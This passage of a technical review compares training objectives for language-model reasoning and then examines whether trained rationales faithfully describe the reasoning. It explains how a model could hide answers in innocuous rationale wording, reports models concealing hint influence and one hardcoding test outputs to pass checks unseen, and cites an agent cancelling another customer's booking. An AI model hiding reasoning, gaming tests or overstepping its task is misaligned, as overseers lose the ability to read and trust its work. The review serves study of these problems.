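| $p$ (expected reward) | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ (GRPO) | 0.23 | 2.00 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| $\log p$ (log-likelihood) | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.20 |

If the contrast is equally large for both questions, maximizing expected reward updates the model 3.4 times as much on the easier question as on the harder one, and GRPO updates it 1.8 times as much. Maximizing log-likelihood updates it almost five times as much on the harder question. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* reports the corresponding pattern in measured gradients, which were larger under its method, MaxRL, than under GRPO on questions with success rates near zero.

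The same paper explains the extra attention to hard questions with a series:

$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{(1-p)^k}{k}.$$

Here $(1-p)^k$ is the probability that $k$ attempts all fail. Expected reward equals the first term alone, up to a constant. At 80% accuracy that term is −0.20, close to the full logarithm of −0.22, but at 5% it is −0.95 while the logarithm is −3.00. Averaging over the successes among $N$ attempts recovers the first $N$ terms, so sampling more brings the objective closer to the logarithm and also makes the estimate more precise.

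Davis and Recht doubt that any one of these functions is best. A sufficiently flexible model maximizes all of them by answering every question correctly. They compare choosing a function to choosing between two standard classification losses, where the better one depends on the task. They also see no clear justification for the logarithm when a question has many correct answers.

In practice, however, training stops well before a perfect score, and the weighting made a large difference in experiments. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (MaxRL) trained a 3-million-parameter model on a million mazes. MaxRL with 4 attempts per maze beat RLOO, a form of REINFORCE, with 128 attempts, and MaxRL with 16 beat GRPO with 128. In a second experiment, a 360-million-parameter language model trained on GSM8K for up to 50 passes through the data. GRPO and RLOO peaked after about 10 passes, while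 MaxRL learned more slowly at first, overtook them at about 30 passes and reached a higher peak. On Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on four mathematics benchmarks. These results are good evidence that the weighting matters for small models, but they don't establish whether it does for large ones.

### Where training ends

The grapes question shows where training with each objective ends up. Assume again that training changes only the prior over rationales, so rationale A still leads to the right answer 90% of the time, B 50% of the time and C never.

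| | A | B | C | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Posterior under the fixed model | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.69 |
| EM, one round | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.69 |
| EM, two rounds | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.75 |
| EM, three rounds | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0 | 0.80 |
| EM, ten rounds | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Maximum expected reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |

Pure reward maximization puts all the probability on A. A sampler that matches the posterior under a fixed model stays at 0.47 and 0.53 however long it trains. EM reaches the same probabilities after one round, but it then refits the prior, so every round favors A again and EM converges to the same result as reward maximization. The outcome therefore depends more on whether the prior stays fixed than on whether the method is called inference or reinforcement learning.

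Even this difference can disappear with a yes-or-no checker. If the final answer counts as part of the rationale, A and B both earn a reward of 1 when they end in the cart, and any mixture of those two outputs maximizes expected reward. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* that, when training penalizes moving away from the current model, the ideal update multiplies the probabilities of equally rewarded outputs by the same factor. A series of such updates would preserve the ratio of 0.09 to 0.10 and approach the posterior probabilities of 0.47 and 0.53.

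Ordinary gradient steps don't preserve the odds between A and B. In a model with one adjustable number (a logit) for each possible output, a policy gradient changes each logit by the output's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. B's logit therefore rises by 0.10 for every 0.09 that A's rises, and B's lead grows. Using the logarithm of accuracy scales both changes equally, so it doesn't help on a single question.

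Sampling noise also reduces variety. Suppose two rationales are equally good and equally probable, and each round draws 16 successful samples and refits the model to their exact proportions. Chance moves the proportions away from one half, although neither rationale gains on average, and the next round starts from the new proportions. The probability that two draws differ is multiplied by 15/16 each round, so it falls from 0.50 to about 0.14 after 20 rounds.

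Huang and colleagues prove a more general version of this result for a model that repeatedly trains on its own outputs without any selection. Under a concavity condition, the model's expected entropy, a measure of the spread of a distribution, falls even though the average update is zero. Their theory predicts that expected entropy falls even when the sign of the training signal is reversed, which makes each sampled output less probable, and their experimental results matched this prediction.

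A fixed target helps protect against this drift. If a GFlowNet loses a rationale by chance, its target still includes that rationale, although training has to sample it again to correct the error. In EM and reinforcement learning without a fixed reference, the target changes along with the model. Huang and colleagues propose a penalty only on drift among the successful outputs, which leaves the model freer to raise its success rate than an ordinary KL penalty would.

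### Posterior inference as KL-regularized reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning often includes a KL penalty that keeps the trained model close to the original. For a sampler $q$ and a reward $r(z)$, the objective is

$$J(q) = \sum_z q(z)\, r(z) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z) \,\|\, p(z \mid x)\big),$$

where $\lambda$ is the penalty weight and $p(z \mid x)$ belongs to the original, frozen model. Writing out the KL divergence and combining the terms gives

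$$J(q) = -\lambda \sum_z q(z) \log \frac{q(z)}{p(z \mid x)\, e^{r(z)/\lambda}}.$$

Now define a normalized target

$$q^*(z) = \frac{p(z \mid x)\, e^{r(z)/\lambda}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{z} p(z \mid x)\, e^{r(z)/\lambda}.$$

Substituting it gives

$$J(q) = \lambda \log Z - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z) \,\|\, q^*(z)\big).$$

Since $Z$ does not depend on $q$, the objective is highest when $q = q^*$. If the reward is $\log p(y \mid x, z)$ and $\lambda = 1$, then $e^{r(z)}$ is the likelihood, $Z$ is the marginal likelihood, $q^*$ is the posterior, and the objective is the ELBO.

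Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, set out the general form of this connection, drawing on earlier work. Levine defines a yes-or-no variable for whether an action is "optimal", which is true with probability $e^{r}$, and infers the actions given that it is true. In the latent-variable model, the corresponding event is a correct answer, and $e^{r}$ is its actual probability. Levine warns that this kind of simple inference becomes too optimistic in a random environment, because it can treat a lucky outcome as if the agent could choose it. Writing a rationale avoids the problem, since adding a given token to a text has only one possible result.

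Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, applied the result to language models. They argue that regularized reinforcement learning succeeds because of the KL penalty. Without it, the optimum is a model that produces only the highest-scoring texts, even if the score perfectly captures human preferences. They also distinguish choosing the wrong target distribution from approximating the right one badly. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) briefly proves the equivalence for any penalty weight and applies it to agents that take a series of actions.

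With reward $\log p(y \mid x, z)$ and penalty weight $\lambda$, the target is proportional to $p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)^{1/\lambda}$. Each exact round of EM multiplies the prior by the likelihood once more, so $k$ rounds on a single question give the same distribution as one regularized run with $\lambda = 1/k$. For the grapes question, A's share is 0.47 after one round ($\lambda = 1$), 0.62 after two ($\lambda = 1/2$) and 0.74 after three ($\lambda = 1/3$). Repeated refitting gradually removes the penalty, as does replacing the reference model with the newly trained one during reinforcement learning.

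The target also depends on the choice of reward. A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise gives the same target as the asynchronous GFlowNet system, with $\beta = 1/\lambda$. With this reward and $\lambda = 1$, the grapes model would answer correctly only 39% of the time, so the penalty must be much weaker for the target to come close to a posterior.

### GFlowNet losses in reinforcement learning

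GFlowNet fine-tuning has the same optimum, and its loss also has a counterpart in reinforcement learning. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds $\alpha$ times the entropy of the model's choices to the reward. With $\alpha = 1$ and a final reward of $\log p(z, y \mid x)$, its objective is

$$\sum_z q(z) \log p(z, y \mid x) - \sum_z q(z) \log q(z),$$

which is once again the ELBO.

*Path consistency learning*, a maximum-entropy algorithm from 2017, gives every partial text a value $V$, the expected future reward including the entropy bonus. If there is no reward before the end, an optimal model satisfies the following condition for any two openings of lengths $i < j$:

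$$V(z_{1:i}) = V(z_{1:j}) - \alpha \sum_{k=i+1}^{j} \log q(z_k \mid z_{1:k-1}).$$

The algorithm minimizes the squared difference between the two sides. Subtrajectory balance uses a "flow" $F$ in place of $V$. When a text can stop after any token, $F(z_{1:i})$ equals $R(z_{1:i})/q(\top \mid z_{1:i})$, the score of stopping there divided by the probability of stopping. Setting $V = \alpha \log F$ makes the two differences equal up to a factor of $\alpha$, and the squared losses equal up to a factor of $\alpha^2$. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) proves this equivalence for GFlowNets in general, including those that can build an object in several orders, which need an additional reward at each step. That reward is zero for text, because the only possible previous state is the same text without its last token.

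Hu and colleagues noted the equivalence for text in 2023 and described GFlowNets as "diversity-seeking reinforcement learning algorithms". Zhu and colleagues prove a similar result for trajectory balance. On fresh samples from the current model, minimizing the trajectory balance loss is equivalent in expected gradient to minimizing the reverse KL divergence from the model to the target. When the target includes the original model's probabilities, minimizing this divergence is KL-regularized reinforcement learning. GFlowNet losses are still useful for training on stored attempts, but their target distribution alone doesn't distinguish them from KL-regularized reinforcement learning.

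### Does matching a distribution preserve variety?

Hu and colleagues argue that reward-maximizing methods settle on a few kinds of output, and that this makes errors in the reward more harmful. A model that loses variety often exploits those errors too, but either problem can occur without the other.

There is strong evidence that reward training reduces variety. Reasoning studies usually measure variety with pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reviews several studies in which variety fell during reinforcement learning, and notes that it can also fall during supervised fine-tuning. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that variety declines continuously without a KL penalty. Adding the penalty preserved some variety but lowered training accuracy, a poor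 tradeoff if the original model was weak.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the decline in diversity to the expected-return objective itself and proposes dividing each reward by the probability of its outcome. In the simple logit model, this would cancel the advantage of outputs that are already common.

A KL penalty does not guarantee variety either. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show that common settings specify a target with little variety, so a model can collapse by matching it correctly. For two rationales, the target odds are

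$$\frac{q^*(z_1)}{q^*(z_2)} = \frac{p(z_1 \mid x)}{p(z_2 \mid x)} \exp\left(\frac{r(z_1) - r(z_2)}{\lambda}\right).$$

With a penalty weight of 0.001, a reward difference of 0.01 multiplies the odds of the higher-reward output over the other by about 22,000. Two outputs with equal rewards keep their original odds whatever the penalty weight, so a correct method that the original model writes a thousand times less often than another remains a thousand times rarer. GX-Chen and colleagues raise the rewards of good but rare outputs until the target distribution gives all good outputs the same probability. This increased variety without reducing quality in language models and in models that design molecules.

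Exact posterior sampling has the same limitation for reasoning. When two rationales make the answer equally likely, their relative odds stay the same as under the original model. Sampling therefore keeps the variety that model already had, which may be very little.

The strongest evidence that a different objective helps comes from log-likelihood weighting. On the two Qwen3 models, MaxRL's pass@k was higher than both the original model's and GRPO's in seven of eight comparisons. With a perfect checker to select correct answers, it needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than GRPO. Its advantage probably comes from continuing to learn from questions to which GRPO gives little weight. GRPO pushed success rates on individual questions toward 0 or 1, while MaxRL kept them more spread out. The advantage can't come from sampling in proportion to a fixed score, because MaxRL has no fixed target distribution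 and refits its posterior at every step.

FlowRL and GFlowRL provide weaker evidence for useful variety, as their programming results showed. Liu and colleagues also varied GFlowRL's $\beta$, which controls how sharply the target favors high rewards, from 1 to 15. Average accuracy stayed between 36.4% and 38.2%, so the exact shape of the intended target seems to matter little.

### Does it resist a flawed score?

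Suppose the grapes model writes a nonsense rationale, D, once in a thousand attempts, and a fault in the scorer gives D a likelihood of 1. A model that maximized reward would produce only D, because D's score is higher than A's 0.9. The posterior under the fixed model would give D a probability of about 0.5%. Repeated EM would raise that to about 3% after ten rounds and more than 50% after 44.

The fixed prior protects the model here because D is rare under the original model. It does not protect against flawed outputs that the original model readily writes, such as the repeated expressions that scored well in the 2023 arithmetic experiment. A developer who weakens the KL penalty to get more reward also weakens the prior's protection.

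The available experiments don't show that a KL penalty does much to prevent over-optimization in practice. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) discusses earlier tests in which developers trained models against a proxy, an imperfect stand-in for the quality they wanted. At the same KL distance from the original model, training with an explicit KL penalty produced more proxy reward than early stopping but no more true reward, even though the penalized objective has the same optimum as Bayesian inference.

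Most of the more recent evidence on reward exploitation comes from image generators. *TMPO* (2026) argues that a model trained with a KL penalty still optimizes a single reward and therefore risks collapse, so it trains the model to match a distribution derived from the reward instead. This difference is partly a matter of wording, since a KL-regularized objective also has a target distribution. *Reward Score Matching* (2026) found no sign that its gains came from exploiting the reward more than the baselines did. A separate measure of alignment with the prompt rose, but a measure that also covers aesthetics and general human preference fell modestly late in training. The reward favored simple, unambiguous images that a detector could easily recognize, so the model may have learned that preference too.

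Reward exploitation can also come from the implementation. *GRPO-Guard* (2025) found that a bias in the importance ratios of image generators let overconfident updates escape GRPO's usual limits, so the model over-optimized an imperfect reward. Fixing that bias addresses a different problem from changing the target distribution. *GFlowRL* reports that when language models were trained on a noisier reward than those for mathematics and code, FlowRL failed to converge, while GFlowRL trained stably. Both methods aim to match a reward-based distribution, so that aim was not enough to make training robust.

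None of these experiments tested Hu and colleagues' claim directly by giving reasoning models the same deliberately flawed score and comparing a fixed prior with a refitted one. The case for resistance to such flaws still rests mainly on the mathematics of a fixed prior, and it applies only to errors that the prior makes rare.

The table compares the objectives, with optima for the grapes question when training changes only the prior.

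| Objective | Score | Held fixed | Optimum | Weight of a 5% question relative to an 80% one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | Correctness | Nothing | All A | 1/16 |
| GRPO without a KL penalty | Correctness relative to the group | Nothing | All A | About 1/9 |
| Log-likelihood, including repeated EM | Correctness or answer probability | Posterior, within each round | All A | 1 |
| KL-regularized RL, $\lambda = 1$ | Log-probability of the answer | Original model | A 0.47, B 0.53 | No accuracy factor |
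| GFlowNet fine-tuning | Prior times likelihood | Original model | A 0.47, B 0.53 | No accuracy factor |

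## Do rationales trained this way describe the reasoning?

Training can make a model's rationales lead to the right answer more often without making them describe more accurately how the model reached its answer. Three properties of a rationale are easy to confuse. It can be probable given the answer, its steps can be correct, and it can be *faithful*, meaning it describes what actually led the model to its answer.

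One rationale for simplifying 16/64 cancels the two sixes, an invalid method that gives the right answer, 1/4. Another divides the top and bottom by 16. A model might also have memorized that 16/64 is 1/4 and write either rationale anyway.

| What the model writes | What produced the answer | Correct steps? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel the sixes | Canceling the sixes | No | Yes |
| Cancel the sixes | Memory | No | No |
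| Divide both by 16 | Dividing both by 16 | Yes | Yes |
| Divide both by 16 | Memory | Yes | No |

All four cases end in 1/4, so a yes-or-no checker like that of Phan and colleagues gives each a likelihood of 1. As with the flawed rationale for the grapes question, only other questions can discourage canceling digits. For example, canceling the threes in 13/39 gives 1/9 instead of 1/3. Other questions can't encourage faithfulness even in this indirect way, because the first two rows contain the same text and any objective that scores only the text gives them the same score.

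Faithfulness is also hard to measure. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) points out that researchers have no separate way to find out what a model's real reasoning was, so they rely on indirect tests. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, name three conditions that such tests can address:

- *Sufficiency*: the rationale is enough to determine the answer. In the notation of information theory, the uncertainty $H(y \mid z)$ is low.
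- *Completeness*: once we know the rationale, the question tells us almost nothing more about the model's answer, so $I(x; y \mid z) \approx 0$.
- *Necessity*: changing the rationale changes the answer.

When the answer came from memory, the division by 16 is still sufficient to reach 1/4, but it isn't necessary, because the model would have answered 1/4 whatever it wrote.

### An argument for trust

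Latent-variable training seems to offer a reason to trust rationales anyway:

1. Training favors rationales that make the answer predictable, so a rationale must carry the information that leads to the answer.
2. The prior favors text that the model would ordinarily write, so the information is in ordinary language.
3. A reader can therefore check the reasoning.

*Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) makes a version of this argument for a training method designed to satisfy the first premise. Most of the methods covered so far don't satisfy it, because their likelihood, $p(y \mid x, z)$, depends on the question as well as the rationale. If a model gives the right answer with probability 0.95 without a rationale, adding one can raise the log-likelihood by at most 0.05, so training gives almost no reward for a useful rationale. If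 that probability is 0.25, a rationale can raise the log-likelihood by as much as 1.39.

### When the question is enough

Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) report both situations in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*. They rewarded rationales by the log-probability of the reference answer, as the simplest form of JEPO does. The rationales contributed on MATH, where a Llama model with 3 billion parameters solved 43.3% of the test problems after this training and 14.4% after fine-tuning to answer directly.

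On mathematical proofs, the same reward shortened the average rationale from 474 tokens to 9, including formatting. The trained model and a model fine-tuned without rationales both predicted the reference proofs with an average log-probability of −1.11 per token. Rationales also shrank early in training on MATH but later recovered.

This is partly because, before training, longer rationales went with lower log-probabilities for the correct answer, so the reward initially favored short ones. Kwiatkowski and colleagues also suggest that a model may do its reasoning internally while it writes a long answer. On proofs, Tang and colleagues did get better results than supervised fine-tuning, but they trained for about ten times as long.

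A long rationale isn't evidence that its text helps the model predict the answer, either. With VeriFree's reward, which uses the reference answer's probability instead of its log-probability, the rationales for proofs stayed at about 470 tokens, but the model didn't get better at predicting the proofs.

Viteri and colleagues close this gap by having the model read the question, write a rationale of limited length, and then predict the answer from the rationale alone. The reward is $\log p(y \mid z)$ relative to the same quantity for an untrained copy of the model. A KL penalty with a weight of 0.1 keeps the rationales close to what the untrained copy would write. The method is similar to LaTRO, except that the answer does not depend directly on the question.

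Hiding the question lowered average accuracy over five sets of questions to 66.6%, compared with 70.2% for a version that could still see the question. The largest drop was on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test (55.5% against 68.7%).

To test whether the model used its rationales, Viteri and colleagues damaged them by deleting tokens, replacing characters or cutting off one end. Averaged over the types of damage, the model without access to the question lost 25 percentage points more accuracy than the model with access on ARC, a set of science questions, and 5 points more on GSM8K. On long addition problems it lost 1.5 points less. Some of this difference comes from the design of the comparison, because a model that can see the question can solve it again when its rationale is damaged, while the other model has only the damaged rationale. The test shows that the answer depends on the text,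 but not that the text records how the model found the answer. Viteri and colleagues acknowledge that the model could work out the answer while reading the question and then write a justification, and they don't claim that the rationales are fully faithful.

### Private codes

The second premise is that the prior keeps rationales in ordinary language, but ordinary-looking language can carry a hidden message. Suppose a question has four options, and a model is equally likely to start its rationale with "First", "So", "Okay" or "Well". If the model learns to choose the opening word that stands for the answer, and to read that word when it answers, the rest of the rationale can be about anything and still look normal.

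The KL penalty limits such codes without ruling them out. Always choosing one of four equally likely openings has a KL divergence of $\log 4 \approx 1.39$ from the prior. If the code raises the probability of the right answer from 0.25 to 1, the log-likelihood rises by the same amount. The two cancel when the penalty weight is 1, as in the ELBO, but with a weight of 0.1 the penalty is only 0.14, so the code improves the objective.

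When training updates the likelihood $p(y \mid x, z)$ together with the distribution that generates the rationales, the rationales can come to use a code that only those two distributions share. In the method of Zhou and colleagues, training also changes the prior, because it is part of the reasoner being trained. If the reasoner learns from coded rationales, it will start to use the code on questions whose answers it can predict without a rationale, and the penalty for those questions will fall.

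A frozen likelihood model makes such a code much harder to learn, because training doesn't change how that model responds to "Okay". Hu and colleagues' GFlowNet fine-tuning uses a frozen model for both the prior and the likelihood. TRICE's fixed checker offers less protection than it seems to, because it checks only the final answer. The model being trained generates that answer from its own rationale, so it can still learn a code for its own use.

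Some evidence suggests that codes didn't develop in the experiments with the hidden question. Viteri and colleagues took rationales that a Llama model wrote for GSM8K and gave them to Mistral, Phi-3.5 Mini and the much smaller GPT-2. As training made the rationales more useful to Llama, they also became more useful to the other models, which had no chance to learn a private code. This is good evidence that the rationales contained readable information. But a rationale that only stated the answer in plain English would also pass this test, and a code could coexist with readable text.

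### Hindsight and the limits of checking

Even a plainly worded rationale may be an explanation after the fact. STaR's hinted rationales and those from a variational proposal come from a model that already has the answer, so they can leave out the search, the dead ends and the reasons for rejecting other answers. The final model may still be faithful, since it writes without seeing the answer and may follow the steps it has learned to write. But it may also learn to settle on an answer early and then write a rationale that justifies it.

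A reader can still check whether the argument is valid, which helps assess correctness even if it reveals little about faithfulness. For long rationales, another language model usually does the checking. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) introduced CoT-Pass@K, which counts a correct answer only if a judging model also approves the reasoning. The paper also reports a manual inspection of many solutions, which confirmed that before reinforcement learning, models often reached correct answers through flawed reasoning.

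The automated judges are poor at detecting such flaws. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) made controlled edits that corrupted either the reasoning or the final answer. Corrupting the reasoning hardly changed how often any judge approved a solution. Two of the judges rejected most solutions with a wrong final answer, but rejected fewer when the same wrong answer appeared throughout the reasoning. The judge used in the original study approved most solutions with wrong answers. Approval by these judges is therefore weak evidence that the steps are correct.

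### Evidence from faithfulness tests

Direct faithfulness tests of models trained with STaR, TRICE or GFlowNet fine-tuning are hard to find and may not exist. The damaged-rationale experiment is the closest to such a test for a likelihood objective. Most of the evidence comes from models trained with outcome rewards. It is relevant because those rewards also favor rationales that lead to the right answer, but the results may not apply exactly.

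One common test adds a cue to the question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B). Researchers look only at cases where the cue changes the model's answer, and check whether the rationale acknowledges the cue's influence. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the professor's influence in 59% of these cases, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model but no comparable reasoning training. Reasoning models from two other families also acknowledged the influence of cues more often than their ordinary counterparts. Other cues gave lower rates. When the cue was a user asking "Are you sure?", almost no model acknowledged that the question had changed its answer.

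Chua and Evans suggest that ordinary chat models do worse because their training rewards the whole response, including the reasoning. A response that admits to following a professor's opinion over its own analysis looks bad to a judge. They didn't have the companies' reward models, so they used GPT-4o to score responses, and it strongly preferred those that hid the cue's influence. Neither outcome rewards nor latent-variable objectives create this particular pressure.

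However, exact posterior sampling preserves the prior's flaws as well as its variety. A model that left an influential cue out of 93% of its rationales would keep doing so at the same rate if rationales with and without the cue led to the right answer equally often.

Later results vary widely between models. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A keyword count found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young also reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

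These comparisons involve finished models, which differ in many ways besides their use of outcome rewards. Following one model through training gives clearer evidence. Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics problems with ordinary outcome rewards and, at several points during training, tested it on problems with wrong hints added. Among the responses that followed a hint, the share that mentioned it fell as training went on, even though the training problems contained no hints.

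They also trained a small Gemma model on arithmetic problems with a hint that was right 75% of the time. The model increasingly followed the hint but rarely mentioned it. In a third experiment, the model had to repair faulty code and got a reward for passing visible tests. It often wrote a table of the expected outputs instead of fixing the code, and its reasoning almost never revealed this.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured two other properties before and after reinforcement learning on 40 puzzle and mathematics tasks. The first is how much the answer depends on the rationale. They cut each rationale off after every token and recorded $p_k$, the probability that the model gives its eventual answer after the first $k$ tokens. For a rationale of $T$ tokens, its *causal importance* is

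$$\frac{1}{T} \sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}(p_k, p_T),$$

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence. It is zero if the model is as sure of its answer before writing as it is afterward.

The second property is sufficiency for an outside reader. After any statement of the answer was deleted from the rationale, GPT-4o-mini tried to work out the answer from what remained, once with the question and once without it. The rationale passes if both attempts give the same answer.

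With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. Both measures improved reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. On one task, the model learned to transform a grid of numbers more accurately while its rationales turned into vague plans with no intermediate grids.

Yu and colleagues then trained the model to answer without reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended up low, this version was about 5 points more accurate on average than the one that reasoned. Where at least one measure was high, the version that reasoned was 18 points better. This supports the objection to the first premise. If the model can answer from the question alone, training can raise accuracy without making the rationale useful.

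### Does supervised training do better?

Some comparisons favor supervised training over reinforcement learning. In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) inserted a flawed argument at the start of a model's reasoning and examined how the model continued. They counted the reasoning as faithful only if the inserted argument had some effect and the reasoning either was consistent with the answer or explained any change of position. Across 12 open models, 49.7% of outputs failed, mostly because the reasoning and the answer were inconsistent. Comparisons within model families suggested that supervised fine-tuning tends to preserve faithfulness and that adding reinforcement learning can reduce it, even when accuracy holds up. However, a model also fails the test if it ignores the flawed argument and keeps its original conclusion, although many users would prefer that behavior.

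In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers before and after reasoning on multiple-choice questions about common sense, science and logic. Models that had learned to reason by supervised training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs changed their answer 65% of the time, compared with 24% for models trained with reinforcement learning and 25% for ordinary instruction-following models. The supervised models therefore relied much more on their rationales, but some of those rationales gradually steered them to the answer suggested by a cue without mentioning the cue. In other cases, a reinforcement-trained model's rationale mentioned the cue, but the model had been confident in the suggested answer from the start.

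A rationale can thus influence an answer without being faithful, or be faithful without influencing the answer. Jia and colleagues found another case in which supervised training lacked its usual advantage. On hard science questions, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs acknowledged hints that influenced its answers 54.3% of the time, compared with 89.4% for Qwen3-8B.

### Possible remedies

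The most direct way to improve correctness is to score the steps. This multiplies the usual target by a score $v(z)$, making it proportional to $p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)\, v(z)$. If $v$ is 1 for dividing by 16 and 0.1 for canceling the sixes, the odds shift tenfold toward the valid method. Gui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FaithRL*, penalize unsupported steps but credit valid partial derivations. They report fewer hallucinations and a larger share of supported steps, with no general loss of accuracy.

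*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) also found gains in small models. Training that rewarded only the steps raised the score on the full test set from 0.33 to 0.64. But this score measures whether the final answer is correct, though its name is almost the same as that of the measure that uses a judge. The step rewards also made the rationales wordier. Even a perfect step checker would not catch the cases in the last row of the 16/64 table, where a model writes a valid derivation for an answer it remembered.

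A stronger KL penalty toward the question-only prior keeps rationales natural and penalizes private codes more heavily, but it doesn't guarantee that the model uses the rationales. When Kwiatkowski and colleagues strengthened this KL penalty for long answers, the rationales stopped shrinking but performance got worse. Rewarding longer rationales had the same effect.

Training can also include a test of whether changes to a rationale affect the answer. Yu and colleagues added either causal importance or sufficiency to the outcome reward. Each reward generally improved both measures, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could inflate its sufficiency score by copying the question into its rationale, so Yu and colleagues measured sufficiency again after removing any restatement of the question, and it still improved.

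A few worked examples before reinforcement learning also helped. Yu and colleagues chose eight tasks on which both measures had fallen almost to zero and used another model, o3-mini, to write step-by-step explanations for them. The table gives approximate values at the end of reinforcement learning.

| Explanations used for fine-tuning | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
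| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy also rose, from about 30% without explanations to 50–63% with the larger sets. This is encouraging for latent-variable methods, which depend heavily on the rationales a model can already write.

Jia and colleagues changed the update instead of the reward. In their most successful method, only the rationale's tokens contribute directly to the parameter update, so the model learns less from shortcuts between the question and the answer. On the mathematics problems without training hints, the model was as accurate as one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. It followed wrong hints about as often, but about 90% of the rationales that did so mentioned the hint. In the code-repair experiment, the model still cheated on the visible tests, but its reasoning now usually showed it. The method doesn't depend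 on how the reward is computed, so it could probably also be combined with a likelihood objective.

Rewarding faithfulness can limit or slightly reduce accuracy. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), combining rewards for faithfulness and correctness improved faithfulness, but correctness stagnated. In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), which studied question answering with retrieved documents, accuracy fell slightly when faithfulness rewards applied from the beginning of training. Training on outcomes first and then phasing in the faithfulness rewards avoided the loss. For models that also process images, *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) found that faithfulness generally fell during reinforcement learning. Giving credit only when the answer was correct and the reasoning supported it helped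 keep the two consistent. However, when the training data also included misleading inputs, the model learned shortcuts instead of learning to tell valid reasoning from invalid.

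## Do these objectives avoid pressure toward outcomes?

Critics of reinforcement learning worry that rewarding a model for results will teach it to pursue results in ways nobody intended. Latent-variable training can seem safer because it infers missing explanations instead of maximizing a reward. But it also favors rationales that lead to the right answer, and "pressure toward outcomes" can mean at least three things:

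- *Answer pressure*: training favors a rationale because it reaches a given answer. If somebody changed the recorded answer, training would favor different rationales.
- *Score pressure*: training favors a model for scoring well, however it does so. If the scorer had a fault, training would keep pushing the model to exploit it.
- *Consequence pressure*: training favors a model for what its outputs cause in the world. If the world responded differently to the same outputs, training would change the model differently.

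### Four methods compared

The table applies these tests to four training methods. The posterior sampler is a model like Hu and colleagues' GFlowNet, whose target distribution comes from a frozen language model.

| Method | Answer pressure | Score pressure | Consequence pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | Yes | Yes, over repeated rounds | No |
| Posterior sampler | Yes | Weak for exploits that the frozen model rarely writes | No |
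| Reinforcement learning on a fixed answer key | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reinforcement learning in a live environment | Toward success, often with no given answer | Yes | Yes |

The latent-variable methods all have answer pressure, because they are designed to find reasoning that leads to a known answer. If the answer key for the grapes question wrongly listed the fruit basket, STaR would keep only arguments for the fruit basket, and a posterior sampler would learn to write them too. When the given answer is wrong, this pressure produces false explanations like those for the arthritis advertisement.

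Score pressure depends largely on whether the target changes during training. In the earlier example of a faulty scorer, the nonsense rationale stayed rare with a frozen model but eventually became dominant under repeated EM. STaR is similar to repeated EM because the newest model generates the training rationales, so an exploit can spread from one round to the next.

STaR, the posterior sampler and reinforcement learning on a fixed key all score an attempt against a record, so the score doesn't depend on what anyone later does with the answer. In a live environment, the score depends on how other people and systems respond. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe an agent that canceled another customer's reservation after its user asked whether it could move him up a waitlist for a gym class. This happened in ordinary use, but training that rewarded a better place on the list would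 have reinforced the cancellation.

### Fixed answers and live outcomes

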